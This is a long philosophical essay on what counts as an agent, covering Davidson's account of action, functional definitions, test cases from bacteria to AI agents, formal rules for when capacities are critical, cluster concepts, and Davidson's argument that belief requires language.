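# What counts as an agent: life, consciousness, humanity and the capacities that agency requires

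## What an agent is and which cases a definition has to sort

An agent is something that acts, and agency is the capacity to act, or the exercise of that capacity. Between them, philosophers, biologists, lawyers, economists and computer scientists apply the word "agent" to a person signing a contract, a bacterium swimming toward food, a firm raising its prices and a program booking a flight. Which of these are agents depends on what acting requires. Some philosophers think only human beings can act. Others think everything alive can, or any system with the right internal organization, whatever it is made of.

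Nearly everyone starts from the contrast between doing something and having something happen to one. The American philosopher Donald Davidson illustrated it in an essay first published in 1971 and collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). The sound of a violin wakes a man. He dozes, gets up, washes, shaves, goes downstairs, stumbles on the edge of a rug and spills his coffee while fumbling for the newspaper. Getting up and shaving are things he does, while the waking and the stumble happen to him. Dozing is perhaps a borderline case. Grammar doesn't separate the two groups, because "I danced" and "I contracted malaria" have the same form, yet only the first reports something done. Many verbs, such as "coughed" and "rolled out of bed", don't settle whether the person acted, and only further facts about the episode do.

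The contrast matters in practice. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, points out that it would be a mistake to dodge a chasing dog as if it were a flying ball, since the dog corrects its course. Ferrero also separates two uses of the word "agent", one for a kind of being and one for a role in a particular event. The dispute over what agents are is about the kind of being. If someone grabs my arm and lifts it, I am not the agent of that movement, but I am still an agent. A person who is temporarily unconscious is also still an agent, since a capacity can go unused.

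### Two starting definitions

Most philosophers of action begin from intentional action, which is roughly what someone does on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry calls their view the "standard conception". Davidson and the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who published *Intention* in 1957, made it influential. The view explains action in general in terms of intentional action, and closely ties acting intentionally to acting for a reason. On this view, to be an agent is to be able to act intentionally.

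But many things people do unintentionally are still their actions. Davidson compares three cases in which a man spills coffee. In the first, he spills it on purpose. In the second, he means to spill what he thinks is tea, but the cup contains coffee. In the third, someone jiggles his hand. He doesn't intend to spill coffee in either the second or the third case, but only the second spill is his action. Davidson explains that in the second case the man intentionally empties his cup, and that emptying the cup and spilling the coffee are one event under two descriptions. So an event is a person's action if there is some description under which the person did it intentionally. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain, who is Polonius, so killing Polonius is his action even though he didn't do it intentionally under that description. The same account covers mistakes. Strictly speaking,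 nobody can misread a sign intentionally, but a person who misreads a sign is still reading it, and does that intentionally.

Davidson admitted that this criterion explains little. It picks out actions by means of intention, which he thought the more obscure of the two notions, so he looked for help in causation. If a woman poisons a man's grapefruit and he dies of it, she killed him, because something she did caused his death. But this only explains why she is the agent of her act's effects, not what makes the act itself hers. Every such chain starts with an act, usually a movement of the body, that she did not bring about by doing something else. Davidson argued that saying she caused this first act as a person, and not through some earlier event, adds nothing to saying that she did it. In a later introduction to the essays, he conceded that the request for an analysis of agency remained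 unanswered.

The other starting definition, the functional one, leaves reasons out and looks at how a system works. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set it out in 2011 as part of an account of group agents, and Pettit has since explained it with a simple robot. When the robot finds a bottle on its side among the objects on a surface, it sets the bottle upright. Bottles vary in size, shape, distance and direction, so the robot has to register these details and adjust how it moves its wheels, grippers and levers. It therefore has states that represent how things are, a state that sets how things are to be, and the ability to act on both. Under the functional definition, anything with all three is an agent. A machine that swung its arm through the same arc every ten seconds might occasionally right a bottle, but it would not qualify, because nothing in it would respond to where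 the bottle was.

Both definitions count an ordinary adult as an agent. They differ on the robot, which cannot give a reason for standing a bottle up or question whether the task is worth doing. How much this inability matters depends on how strictly one reads "intentional". Ferrero distinguishes a weak reading from a strong one. On the weak reading, the word means little more than goal-directed, perhaps with some mental representation of the goal, and the standard conception comes close to the functional definition. The strong reading includes understanding one's goals as goals, knowing what one is doing, planning, and being willing to give reasons, so the standard conception then covers adult humans and not much else. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires.

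Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to have a belief. Daniel Dennett held that we can appropriately ascribe beliefs and desires wherever doing so yields successful predictions, and by that measure the robot could pass even the standard test. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the standard view require that the system really have inner states with the right content.

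Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their model, which makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. Under that model, a spider is described by what it lacks, such as language, long-term plans and reasons it could state, and this does not explain what it is doing when it builds a web. Pacherie's earlier entry on action for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives more examples, including a cat pouncing on a mouse, a zebra grazing and an infant reaching for a toy. All are purposeful, but all may fall short of intentional action in the strict sense, so cognitive science needs a less demanding notion. The entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a category of goal-directed activity between involuntary behavior and intentional action, and illustrates it with the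 philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider.

Ferrero asks whether human agency is simpler agency with some powers added, or whether the added powers transform the simpler ones. If the simpler powers are transformed, an account of agency that starts from simple cases such as spiders may misdescribe people.

### Agents, moral agents and persons

Some of the confusion arises because adult humans are several things at once. O'Brien remarks in *Intentional agency* that the intentional agents philosophers consider are usually also persons or moral agents, and that those further features are the ones that attract attention.

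An agent is something that acts. A moral agent is one that others can hold to moral requirements and that can be responsible for what it does. Ferrero's dog illustrates the difference. It may have reasons for chasing someone, but it doesn't grasp them as reasons, so nobody can ask it to justify the chase or hold it accountable. People often exempt young children from moral responsibility on similar grounds.

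Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something. An infant has moral status but is not a moral agent. "Person" is harder to define. Frankfurt thought that persons differ from other agents because only persons care about and assess their own motives. For example, a smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes the craving would go away has a desire about a desire. Lawyers use the word in a different sense, in which a company can be a person. Moral agents and persons in Frankfurt's sense are agents by definition, but any link between agency and moral status needs an argument.

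### Ten cases

The following ten cases put most definitions under some strain.

| Case | Human? | Alive? | What makes it useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult | Yes | Yes | The one case on which nearly everyone agrees |
| An infant | Yes | Yes | Reaches for things before it can give reasons |
| A spider | No | Yes | Pursues goals without language |
| A bacterium | No | Yes | Keeps itself going, perhaps without representing anything |
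| A thermostat | No | No | Registers one quantity and has one response |
| A tornado | No | No | Holds together and has huge effects |
| A robot vacuum cleaner | No | No | Learns about its surroundings, for a purpose its makers chose |
| A company | Its members are | Its members are | Reaches decisions through procedures |
| A mob | Its members are | Its members are | Has joint effects without such procedures |
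| An AI agent built on a language model | No | No | Plans and gives reasons in words |

The thermostat is a hard case for the functional definition because it meets the definition on a literal reading. It has a state that varies with the temperature, a setting, and a switch that depends on both. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) discuss a similar device, the motion-sensitive light switch, and grant it only the most basic sort of agency. They go further with the robot vacuum cleaner, which can learn a map of a room by wandering around it, check the dust level from time to time, and switch itself on or off accordingly. They see little reason to deny it some claim to being an agent. A speck of dust in a draft may follow the same path across the floor as the vacuum, but nothing about the speck organizes that path around a task.

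A tornado is a good test of a definition of agency because theorists would not choose to start with it. *Common Agent Theory* (Schellinck, 2026), a set of informal proposals, treats agency as a continuum and places a tornado further along it than a rock or a piece of cloth. In this account, a tornado persists, is distinguishable from its surroundings, and would resist attempts to stop it because of its size and force. Treating it as if it had the goal of continuing to exist might therefore help with prediction. This last step looks weak, because a boulder also resists through its mass, and treating it as if it had a goal does not improve predictions about it.

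The bacterium is a difficult case for definitions that require an agent to represent its goals. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose 2009 account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, count it as a minimal agent because it regulates its exchanges with its environment and so keeps itself in existence. Their account does not require it to represent a goal. They did not count the artificial systems of the time as minimal agents, since those systems had no metabolism to maintain.

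A company and a mob are both groups of people, and either can wreck a building. A company is more organized than a mob, but philosophers dispute whether organization can ever make a group an agent distinct from its members.

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a network that has learned to predict text, works out steps toward a goal and carries them out with software tools. Chai and Railton note that for now the people operating such systems mostly supply the end goals, while the systems form sub-goals and plans. An AI agent does not fit the usual ranking, because it can produce fluent reasons for what it does, which the infant and the spider cannot, but it is not alive and there is no agreement that it believes anything.

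### What a definition is for

Definitions of agency fail when they include too much or too little. "The capacity to make things happen" includes too much. Ferrero's counterexamples are the sun, which causes sunburn, and vinegar, which curdles milk. A tornado would also count as an agent. "The capacity to do things" excludes vinegar only because it leaves "doing" unexplained, and that is the notion the definition needed to explain.

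It can be harder to notice when a definition counts too much as agency. One popular version of the standard view holds that a movement is an intentional action when the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it. Davidson described a climber who wants to shed the weight of another man on his rope and intends to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His intention caused the movement he intended, but the slip was not an action. Defenders reply that the mental state must cause the movement in the right way, but specifying that way has been the theory's most persistent problem.

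The cat and the infant suggest that the strict standard conception is too narrow, as do some cases involving adults. Maria Alvarez and John Hyman, in *Agents and Their Actions* (1998), argue that some human actions are not intentional under any description. Hornsby (1998), in *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law*, mentions Jane, who does not answer a question. Her not answering is not an event, so a test like Davidson's cannot apply to it. In legal cases of recklessness, negligence and strict liability, people can be responsible for an effect even though they did not intentionally do, or fail to do, anything of the relevant kind. Hornsby concludes that legal and moral questions need a broader conception of agency than the theory of action alone provides.

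Whether a result counts as a failure depends on what the definition is for. One purpose is to report how people use the word. Alvarez and Hyman hold that there are inanimate agents, and usage gives some reason to agree, since chemists speak of bleaching agents. According to *On Action and Integration*, Hyman's approach is to define the very general category of act first, so it is not a problem for that approach if vinegar counts as an agent. But ordinary usage may be a limited guide. Ferrero quotes Pamela Hieronymi's remark that "agency" is a "term of art", and people who use a term of art give it the meaning they need.

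A more ambitious aim is to find a natural kind, a grouping that exists whether or not anyone has a word for it and whose members share a feature that explains their other similarities. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that this feature is the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways. By this standard, both organisms and machines can qualify as agents, but an ordinary thermostat does not, however people describe it, because it has no such model. Chai and Railton also speak of a functional kind, but they mean several capacities that work together, with no single essence.

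A definition may instead serve a practical purpose, most often assigning responsibility. Davidson noticed that when we name someone as the agent of an event, we are typically accusing them of it or holding them responsible. A court deciding whom to fine for a chemical spill has reason to care whether companies are agents but not whether bacteria are, while the reverse is true for a biologist studying how cells find food. Chai and Railton note that definitions vary with their purposes and decline to look for a canonical one.

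That resolves some disputes, because the court and the biologist can draw their lines in different places without contradicting each other. It does not resolve a dispute between two biologists who both claim to have found the natural kind when one includes the bacterium and the other excludes it.

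## When a capacity is critical alone and when only together with others

Under the functional definition, Pettit's bottle-righting robot would stop being an agent if it lost its way of registering where the bottles are, its goal, or its ability to act on both. Other definitions might require only most of the capacities on a list, or two essential ones and some of the rest. A system could then lose one capacity and still be an agent, but it might not be one if it lost three.

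### Critical capacities

A capacity is critical in a particular agent if removing it, with everything else unchanged, would end that system's agency. Capacities are collectively critical if losing all of them would end the system's agency but losing only one of them would not. Both terms are shorthand, not established vocabulary.

The definition of "collectively critical" must also require that a system would still be an agent if it kept any one capacity in the set and lost the others. Without this condition, the set could include irrelevant capacities. Suppose a system would remain an agent after losing either learning or autonomy, but not after losing both. Losing learning, autonomy and the ability to whistle would then also end its agency, although whistling has nothing to do with it.

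Philosophers more often speak of necessary and sufficient conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* illustrates them with memory. If memory is a capacity for tracking one's own past, Penelope can remember giving a lecture only if the lecture took place. The lecture taking place is therefore necessary for her to remember it, and her remembering it is sufficient for concluding that it took place. A capacity is necessary for agency if nothing could be an agent without it, and several capacities are jointly sufficient if anything that has them all is an agent.

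Whether a capacity is critical depends on the system, and a capacity is necessary for agency exactly when it is critical in every possible agent. A capacity that isn't necessary can still be critical in one agent and dispensable in another, just as a jammed door traps the people in a house with one door but not in a house with three.

### Five capacities under four rules

This example uses five capacities. Representation (R) is registering how things are, and goals (G) are states that specify how things should be. Action selection (S) is picking one behavior from those available, learning (L) is adjusting to results, and autonomy (A) is doing all this without outside control. If each capacity is either present or absent, there are 32 combinations, and which of them count as agents depends on the rule used to define agency.

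The strictest rule demands all five. Only one combination is then an agent, and every capacity in it is critical.

If agency instead requires any three of five capacities, a system with all five can lose any two and still be an agent, so none of its capacities is critical alone. Any three of them are collectively critical, because losing three leaves only two. A system with exactly three is also an agent, but each of its capacities is critical, because losing any one would end its agency. Representation may work the same way in both systems and still be critical only in the one with three capacities.

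Under a core rule, an agent needs both R and G and at least one of S, L and A. R and G are therefore critical in every agent. If an agent has all five capacities, S, L and A are critical only together, but if it has S and not L or A, S is also critical on its own.

The last rule uses weights: 3 for R, 3 for G, 2 for S, and 1 each for L and A. A system is an agent if its total is at least 6. A system with all five capacities scores 10 and would still have at least 7 after losing any one, so it would remain an agent. A system with only R, S and L scores exactly 6, so it stops being an agent if it loses any of them. Learning has a third of the weight of representation, but the two are equally critical in this system. Similarly, a small shareholder can decide the result of a weighted vote.

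| Rule | Critical in a system with all five | Collectively critical in that system | Combinations that are agents, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | R, G, S, L, A | None | 1 |
| Any three | None | Any three | 16 |
| R, G and one more | R, G | S, L and A | 7 |
| Weights, threshold 6 | None | R and G; R and S; G and S; R, L and A; G, L and A | 14 |

Pettit's robot has R, G and S. Suppose that it doesn't learn, and that it lacks autonomy because its makers chose its task. The all-five rule excludes it and the other three rules include it. But under the weighted rule it could lose S and still score 6, so it would remain an agent even though it could no longer choose a movement. The any-three rule has a similar problem. It counts an unattended weather station that improves its own forecasts as an agent, because the station has R, L and A, even though it has no goals and selects nothing.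 If an agent is something that acts, both results look wrong, which is a reason to put S in the core.

### INUS conditions and cluster concepts

Much of the logic of these rules comes from work on causation. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) considered a house fire that investigators blamed on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. Nor was it sufficient, since the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a working sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were sufficient together, and without the short circuit the other two would not have started a fire. Mackie called a factor like the short circuit an INUS condition, an Insufficient but Necessary part of an Unnecessary but Sufficient condition.

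In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result if the result occurs exactly when "(A and X) or Y" is true, and neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X is whatever must accompany A, and Y covers all the other ways of getting the result.

For agency, the result is being an agent, and the sufficient conditions are sets of capacities. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one capacity makes it insufficient. Under the any-three rule, the minimal sets are the ten possible combinations of three capacities from the five. Each capacity belongs to some of these sets but not all, so each is an INUS condition of agency. Yet none is critical in a system that has all five. The rule alone determines which capacities are INUS conditions, but whether a capacity is critical also depends on which others the system has.

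An INUS condition can also be necessary. Under the core rule, R and G belong to every minimal set, which Mackie's definition allows, though it is not the standard case. The all-five rule has only one minimal set, so there is no alternative set to serve as Y, and Mackie would call each capacity "at least" an INUS condition.

Mackie's term "necessary post factum" also corresponds closely to "critical". A factor is necessary post factum if it belongs to every minimal sufficient condition present on the occasion. In his example, a cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, is injured during a match. He doesn't bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either failure alone would have lost the match, so neither was necessary for the defeat, but the injury was necessary because it caused both. Similarly, a capacity is critical in a system exactly when it belongs to every minimal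 set that the system contains. Under the weighted rule, a system with R, S and L contains only one minimal set, so all three capacities are critical. If the system also has goals (G), it contains three minimal sets (R and G; R, S and L; G, S and L), and no capacity is critical because none belongs to all three.

Exams with a pass mark work the same way. *INUS Conditions and Justification* describes a six-question test on which five or six right answers show mastery, four are borderline, and fewer than four show non-mastery. Of the 64 possible patterns of answers, 7 show mastery, 15 are borderline and 42 show non-mastery. A student can miss any one question and still show mastery. But in six of the seven patterns that show mastery, the student has exactly five right, so one more mistake would have made the result borderline.

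Some concepts may work like such an exam. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no feature is common to all games, which are related by overlapping similarities. Douglas Gasking wrote about groupings of this type in 1960 and called them clusters. According to *Cluster Concepts* (2010), a cluster concept has a weighted list of criteria, none of them necessary or sufficient. Agency is a cluster concept in this sense under the weighted rule and under the any-three rule, which gives the criteria equal weights, but not under the core rule, because that rule makes R and G necessary.

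*Cluster Concepts* argues that philosophers treat too many concepts as clusters, including democracy and art, and that clusters should be used only for diagnosis. A doctor can recognize influenza from a fever, a cough and aching muscles, but the disease does not consist of these symptoms. A list of capacities might likewise be a good way to recognize agents without explaining what makes something an agent.

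Longworth and Scarantino (2010), in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, try to define art with a cluster of criteria. They start from Berys Gaut's ten, which include beauty, the expression of emotion, skill and the intention to make an artwork. Gaut held that all ten together are sufficient, that some smaller selections are too, that none is necessary, and that an artwork must meet at least one. Aaron Meskin pointed out that all four claims would still be true if "made on a Thursday" were added to the list, which is the whistling problem again. He suggested requiring that each criterion belong to some sufficient set that would not be sufficient without it. Longworth and Scarantino build this requirement into their definition, so that something is art if and only if it meets all the criteria in at least one of several such minimal sets.

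Such a definition can include necessary conditions, as long as they are not jointly sufficient, so the core rule is also of this type. Longworth and Scarantino do not expect it to have the known problems of Mackie's theory of causation, because causes are events in time, while a definition relates properties. They rule out sets that presuppose the concept being defined. "Bachelor, husband, father or uncle" covers many kinds of male, but it cannot explain what being male is, because being male is part of what each word means. A definition of agency that lists "choosing actions" risks the same circularity, because only agents act. S therefore has to mean selecting among behaviors, whether or not they are actions.

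### Strict lists

Under the any-three rule and the weighted rule, a system can be an agent without having any capacity that is critical alone. Some theorists would say this is impossible because every agent needs certain capacities. Others could accept it if the system has enough capacities, by number or by weight. A third view is that capacities make a system an agent only when its organization makes them work together.

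Some accounts of agency require every capacity on a strict list. Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions for minimal agency and require all of them. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper written with AI assistants in mind, sets five: perception of the situation, standing commitments, an appraisal of what matters now, selection of behavior within constraints, and feedback that leads to revision. A system that lacks any one of these is not an agent, however capable it is in other ways, so all five are critical in every agent. Ferreira calls this minimum "a floor, not a score". A system must meet it to be an agent at all, and how fully the system realizes the five elements then helps determine how much agency it has. A thermostat falls below the floor because its trigger is fixed and it never appraises what matters.

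A capacity may help make a system an agent even if the system could lose it and remain one. Similarly, a table with six legs may stay up after losing any one of them, but it would be odd to conclude that its legs do not hold it up. This is a problem for one argument for strict lists, which is that if a system can lose a capacity and remain an agent, that capacity was no part of what made it an agent, so whatever does make it an agent must be critical.

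A defender could retreat to a more abstract condition. The core rule doesn't require any particular one of S, L and A, but it does require at least one of them. If we call having at least one of them D, the rule becomes a strict list of R, G and D. D looks like a mere label for "one of these", because selecting, learning and being free of outside control do different jobs. It would be a discovery if they were three ways of doing the same job, as the table's legs are. Still, the pull toward finding something like D is strong. Kingsbury and McKeown-Green (2009), in *Definitions*, observe that many people treat definitions with several alternative sufficient conditions as provisional, because they feel that such definitions don't provide everything one might want.

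Strict lists are also easy to attack, since one agent that lacks any item refutes the list. A man who could no longer learn anything new would still get up, shave and go downstairs, so learning does not seem necessary. An employee who follows detailed orders is still acting, so much autonomy does not seem necessary either. Chai and Railton describe the larva of a sponge, which has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a suitable place to anchor itself on a reef. They count it, like the robot vacuum, as an agent of a limited sort. If they are right, planning is also unnecessary.

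This vulnerability is one of the main reasons Longworth and Scarantino give for preferring several alternative sets. Something that fails to meet one set may meet another, so a counterexample to one set does not refute the whole definition. But if a theorist can answer every counterexample by adding another set, no case will ever count against the definition. Each new set therefore needs some justification besides the case that prompted it.

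Ferreira makes the five-element list harder to refute in another way, by allowing an element to be present only in part. Perhaps a larva that veers away from a threat has appraised it to a very small degree. But each element then needs a threshold for how much of it is enough, which a strict list seemed to avoid.

### Counting and weighing

Counting capacities assumes that they come in units, and they don't. Chai and Railton list seven:

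- representation of the environment, the system's own state and the behaviors open to it
- goal-directedness
- expectation, which assigns expected values to those behaviors
- decision-making
- planning and self-monitoring
- learning
- autonomy, which is exercising the other six more or less without outside control

Someone else could have counted nine capacities by separating planning from self-monitoring and by splitting learning into detecting an unexpected outcome and revising the expectation.

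How we divide the capacities affects which systems count as agents. Under the any-three rule, a system with only R and L is not an agent. If we describe L as two capacities, the system has three and becomes an agent, although nothing about it has changed. Raising the threshold in proportion changes the result for other systems. Three out of five is 60%, and 60% of six is 3.6, so an agent would now need four capacities, and Pettit's robot, with R, G and S, would no longer qualify. Mackie noted in a footnote that a condition may be minimally sufficient under one analysis of the factors and not under another.

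Splitting L into two halves causes this problem only when capacities are counted. A strict list can require both halves instead of L, and a list of minimal sets avoids the problem if both halves replace L wherever it occurs.

Capacities can also overlap. In the list of seven, expectation combines representation with goals, and learning revises expectations, so a system that lost representation could not keep the other six. This complicates the test for a critical capacity, which requires keeping everything else the same. For a capacity like representation, the fair comparison is with a system that also lacks whatever depends on it. Counting capacities is even more complicated, since losing representation would lower the system's total by at least three. Chai and Railton describe each agent by a profile of the capacities it has, without counting them or saying how many of the seven are enough.

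Weights can handle both problems. The two halves of learning could get half a point each, and a capacity that mostly repeats another could get very little. But the weights and the threshold both need some basis. If the threshold in the example rises from 6 to 7, a system with all five capacities can still lose any one of them and still count as an agent. At 8, R and G become necessary, because a system missing either one can score at most 7. That one-point change decides whether anything could be an agent without representing its surroundings, which seems too large a question to settle by adjusting a number.

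Judgments about cases would not determine the weights either. With weights of 4, 4, 3, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 8, all 32 combinations get the same verdict as before. S now counts for three times as much as L instead of twice as much, and no example could show which ratio is correct.

A blurred threshold is less of a worry, since plenty of useful words have one. The six-question test has a borderline band, and Longworth and Scarantino accept that it can be indeterminate whether a set of criteria is sufficient, as long as there are clear cases on either side.

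A more serious objection is that adding up weights assumes that a capacity contributes the same amount whatever accompanies it. Suppose there are two routes to agency. A planner selects its behavior by consulting a representation and a goal, so it has S, R and G. A creature of habit finds out for itself, by trial and error, which responses work, so it has S, L and A. Suppose also that a system with S, R and L is not an agent, and neither is one with S, G and A. No set of weights can fit all four cases. The two agents together have S twice and every other capacity once, and so do the two non-agents, so both pairs must have the same total weight. But if both agents reach the threshold, their total is at least twice the threshold, and if both non-agents fall below it, their total is less than twice the threshold. Real agency may not follow this pattern, but some pattern of this sort is likely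 if capacities matter because of what they do for one another.

### Working together

A box could contain a camera that recognizes bottles, a thermostat set to 20 degrees and a chess program that picks moves, with no connection between them. If these parts supply R, G and S, the box is an agent under the any-three rule, the core rule and the weighted rule. If it also contains a spam filter that learns from its mistakes and runs without supervision, it arguably satisfies the all-five rule too. So strict lists, like counting, can let a collection of unconnected parts qualify as an agent.

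The natural reply is that only the box's parts have these capacities, not the box itself. That is fair, but it requires an account of when a part's capacity belongs to the whole. The obvious account is that it belongs to the whole when the rest of the system can use it, which already depends on how the system is organized. The same question comes up about groups whose capacities are spread over several members.

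Chai and Railton call their seven capacities a "functional kind" because the combination lets a system pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. They treat the larva and the robot vacuum as agents both because each has several of the seven and because the best explanation of its behavior is that it uses outside input and internal resources to accomplish a task. No such explanation works for the box.

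Ferreira rejects what he calls the additive view, on which a system becomes an agent by having a model, memory, tools, planning, goals and perhaps a feedback loop. A system can store facts without being able to tell when they matter, and a language model can reason fluently without keeping any lasting commitment. An element therefore counts toward the minimum only if it helps organize the system's behavior. To meet the five-element minimum, a system must have all five elements, and each must play this role, so the box would fail.

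Sensitivity is one possible test of whether capacities work together. Ferreira says that behavior is sensitive to a factor if changing that factor may change the behavior that the system selects. Pettit's robot passes this test because it moves differently if the bottle is moved or if it is given the goal of laying bottles down. In the box, nothing the camera picks up affects the chess. Sensitivity isn't enough, however. If a wire from the camera to the chess program made each bottle delay the next move by a second, the two parts would interact without serving any common task. An ordinary thermostat also passes the test, since its switch responds to both the room and the dial. Organization can explain what the box lacks, but a definition still has to say which capacities must work together and how much they must be able to do.

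The philosopher Richard Boyd thought instead that some mechanism keeps a cluster's properties together, so that they often occur together, though a member of the kind may lack a few. Ian Hacking had objected that people, not nature, group things into families by resemblance. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, replied that if a kind is useful for explanation and prediction, the causal structure of the world determines which properties belong to its cluster. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that the mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that what matters is whether the cluster is stable enough to support predictions. Ward, in *William Whewell, Cluster Theorist of Kinds*, finds a version of the general approach in the nineteenth century.

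If agency is a cluster of this kind, researchers could discover which capacities belong to it rather than decide. But capacities can regularly occur together without working together. Suppose a factory always packs the same camera, thermostat and chess program into its boxes. Anyone who found the camera could predict the chess program, and the factory would be the mechanism that keeps the cluster stable, but the boxes still wouldn't do anything as wholes. Boyd's theory helps us work out whether agents form a natural kind. To find out whether a particular system is an agent, we also need to know how its capacities affect each other.

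Some arbitrary choices remain even when we look at mechanisms. Craver, in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that convention enters "partly but ineliminably" when we decide which mechanisms define a kind. It also enters when we decide whether two mechanisms are of the same type. The planner and the creature of habit have the same organization if we describe them coarsely, since both match their actions to the results, but they have little in common if we describe them in more detail. These choices are still better constrained than a choice of weights, because an experimenter can cut a connection and see what the system can no longer do.

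If every agent's capacities have to work together, then their organization is critical in every agent. But organization is a relation among capacities rather than a further capacity, so it doesn't amount to a strict list with one item. An agent might remain an agent after losing any one of its capacities, provided the others still worked together, yet stop being one if it kept them all and lost the connections between them.

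## Must an agent be human?

None of the capacities listed so far belongs to humans by definition, yet many philosophers have written about agency as if only people had it. "Only humans are agents" can mean three things. The species claim is that nothing outside our species could act, whatever its abilities. The capacity claim is that an agent needs abilities typical of adult humans, such as language or reflection on one's reasons, but that anything with those abilities would qualify. The so-far claim is that no other agents have been found yet.

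Hardly anyone defends the claim that an agent must be human. If a visitor from another planet learned English and signed a lease, the fact that it wasn't human would be a poor reason to deny that it had signed. Davidson remarked that if he found out his best friend had hatched from an egg, he would probably still believe the friend could think. The law doesn't require the signer of a lease to be human either, since a company can sign one in its own name.

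Some philosophers hold that only humans have the capacities agency requires, and Davidson is the usual example. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, reads him as holding that only human beings meet the conditions for agency, and adds that most philosophers who define autonomous action take humans as its subject. Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, cites Ralf Stoecker as a recent philosopher who denies that animals are agents. But in a footnote to "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson wrote that only creatures with a language can think, and that he happened to believe only men and women have one. A dolphin with a language would disprove his belief about who has language without disproving his claim that thinking requires it.

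Philosophers have mostly derived their criteria for agency from people. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026) point out in *Rethinking personhood and agency* that the usual criteria, such as rationality and long-term projects, are abstractions from human experience, and they call for examining these criteria before applying them to AI systems. Criteria derived from people may still be correct and apply to nonhumans, just as the concept of flying, which people learned from birds and insects, also applies to airplanes.

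### Davidson's argument from language

As an argument about agency, Davidson's reasoning runs as follows:

- An agent has beliefs.
- Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
- Anything that has the concept of belief has a language.
- So an agent has a language.

"Rational Animals" is mainly a defense of the two middle steps. The opening step comes from the standard conception.

Davidson begins with a story from Norman Malcolm in which a dog chases a cat toward an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a nearby maple, but the dog misses this and barks up the oak. Malcolm thought it natural and correct to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. Davidson points out that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and asks whether the dog believes the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. A person could have one of these beliefs without the other, but Davidson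 can make no sense of the question when it is asked about the dog. He also doubts that the dog could believe anything about a tree without many general beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, need water and burn.

Davidson conceded that this shows only that there probably can't be much thought without language. To rule out any thought without language, he turned to surprise. Suppose he believes that he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. He stops believing that the coin is there, but in his view he is surprised only if he also notices the contrast between his old and new beliefs, and so comes to think that the old one was false. That is a belief about a belief, which requires the concept of belief. (Being startled is different and requires no beliefs.) Davidson then claimed that nothing could have the large stock of beliefs that any single belief requires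 without being open to this kind of surprise. He concluded that every believer has the concept of belief.

Davidson linked the concept of belief to language through the concept of truth. Someone who has the concept of belief understands that a belief can be true or false, and therefore that things may not be as one takes them to be. Two people who talk about the same object, and sometimes disagree about it, must understand this. Davidson could think of no other way to acquire the idea. He compared the situation to that of someone bolted to the ground, who could tell in which direction an object lay but often not how far away it was. A person who can move can take a second bearing and work out the distance. For the idea of an objective world, he thought, the second bearing comes from another creature, and language supplies the baseline between the two. He put the word "argument" in quotation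 marks and admitted that he did not know how to show there was no other way.

### Surprise without words

Davidson's appeal to surprise also has a gap. Having a belief plausibly involves being able to change one's mind. A dog that runs to its bowl, finds it empty and goes to look in the kitchen seems to have done that. Davidson needs the dog to be able to notice that it was wrong as well. He asserts that every believer must be able to do this, but that is very close to what he set out to prove.

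Even a creature that notices a conflict between beliefs may not think of either one as false. *Awareness of belief* describes Tom, who thinks it isn't raining and is aware that Molly thinks it is, so one of them must be wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether Tom could be aware of both beliefs without being able to understand that one of them is false. Davidson would say that he could not. If he could, then a creature can be aware of a contrast between beliefs without having the idea of objective truth, and the argument from surprise to language fails at that step.

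Davidson discusses a case that makes his position seem hard to accept. Donald Weiss had imagined Arthur, an alien who hatches alone on Earth, never meets another creature and has no language. Arthur tries twice to hammer out a piece of hot metal and fails. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much hotter fire and succeeds. Davidson agreed that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and reflects on them. But Davidson also held that belief requires language, so he has to say that Arthur is not surprised, whatever Arthur does with the metal. Some readers will find it easier to give up the language requirement than to accept that conclusion.

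Research on children raises a different problem for the claim that having beliefs requires the concept of belief. In a standard test of whether a child understands false beliefs, a character puts some chocolate in one place and leaves, and someone moves it. The experimenter then asks where the character will look. Most three-year-olds name the place where the chocolate is now, as if the character knew it had been moved. Yet these children can talk, and few people would deny that a three-year-old looking for chocolate has a belief about where it is. If a child must pass this test to have the concept of belief, then having beliefs does not require the concept.

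Perhaps a simpler grasp of belief is enough. Some experiments suggest that great apes and infants in their second year anticipate where a person with a false belief will look, though attempts to repeat the infant results have had mixed success. If infants and apes do have such a grasp, they have it without language, and Davidson's other step fails. Roskies argues in *Davidson on Believers* that however one interprets "concept of belief", the developmental and animal evidence makes some premise false. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

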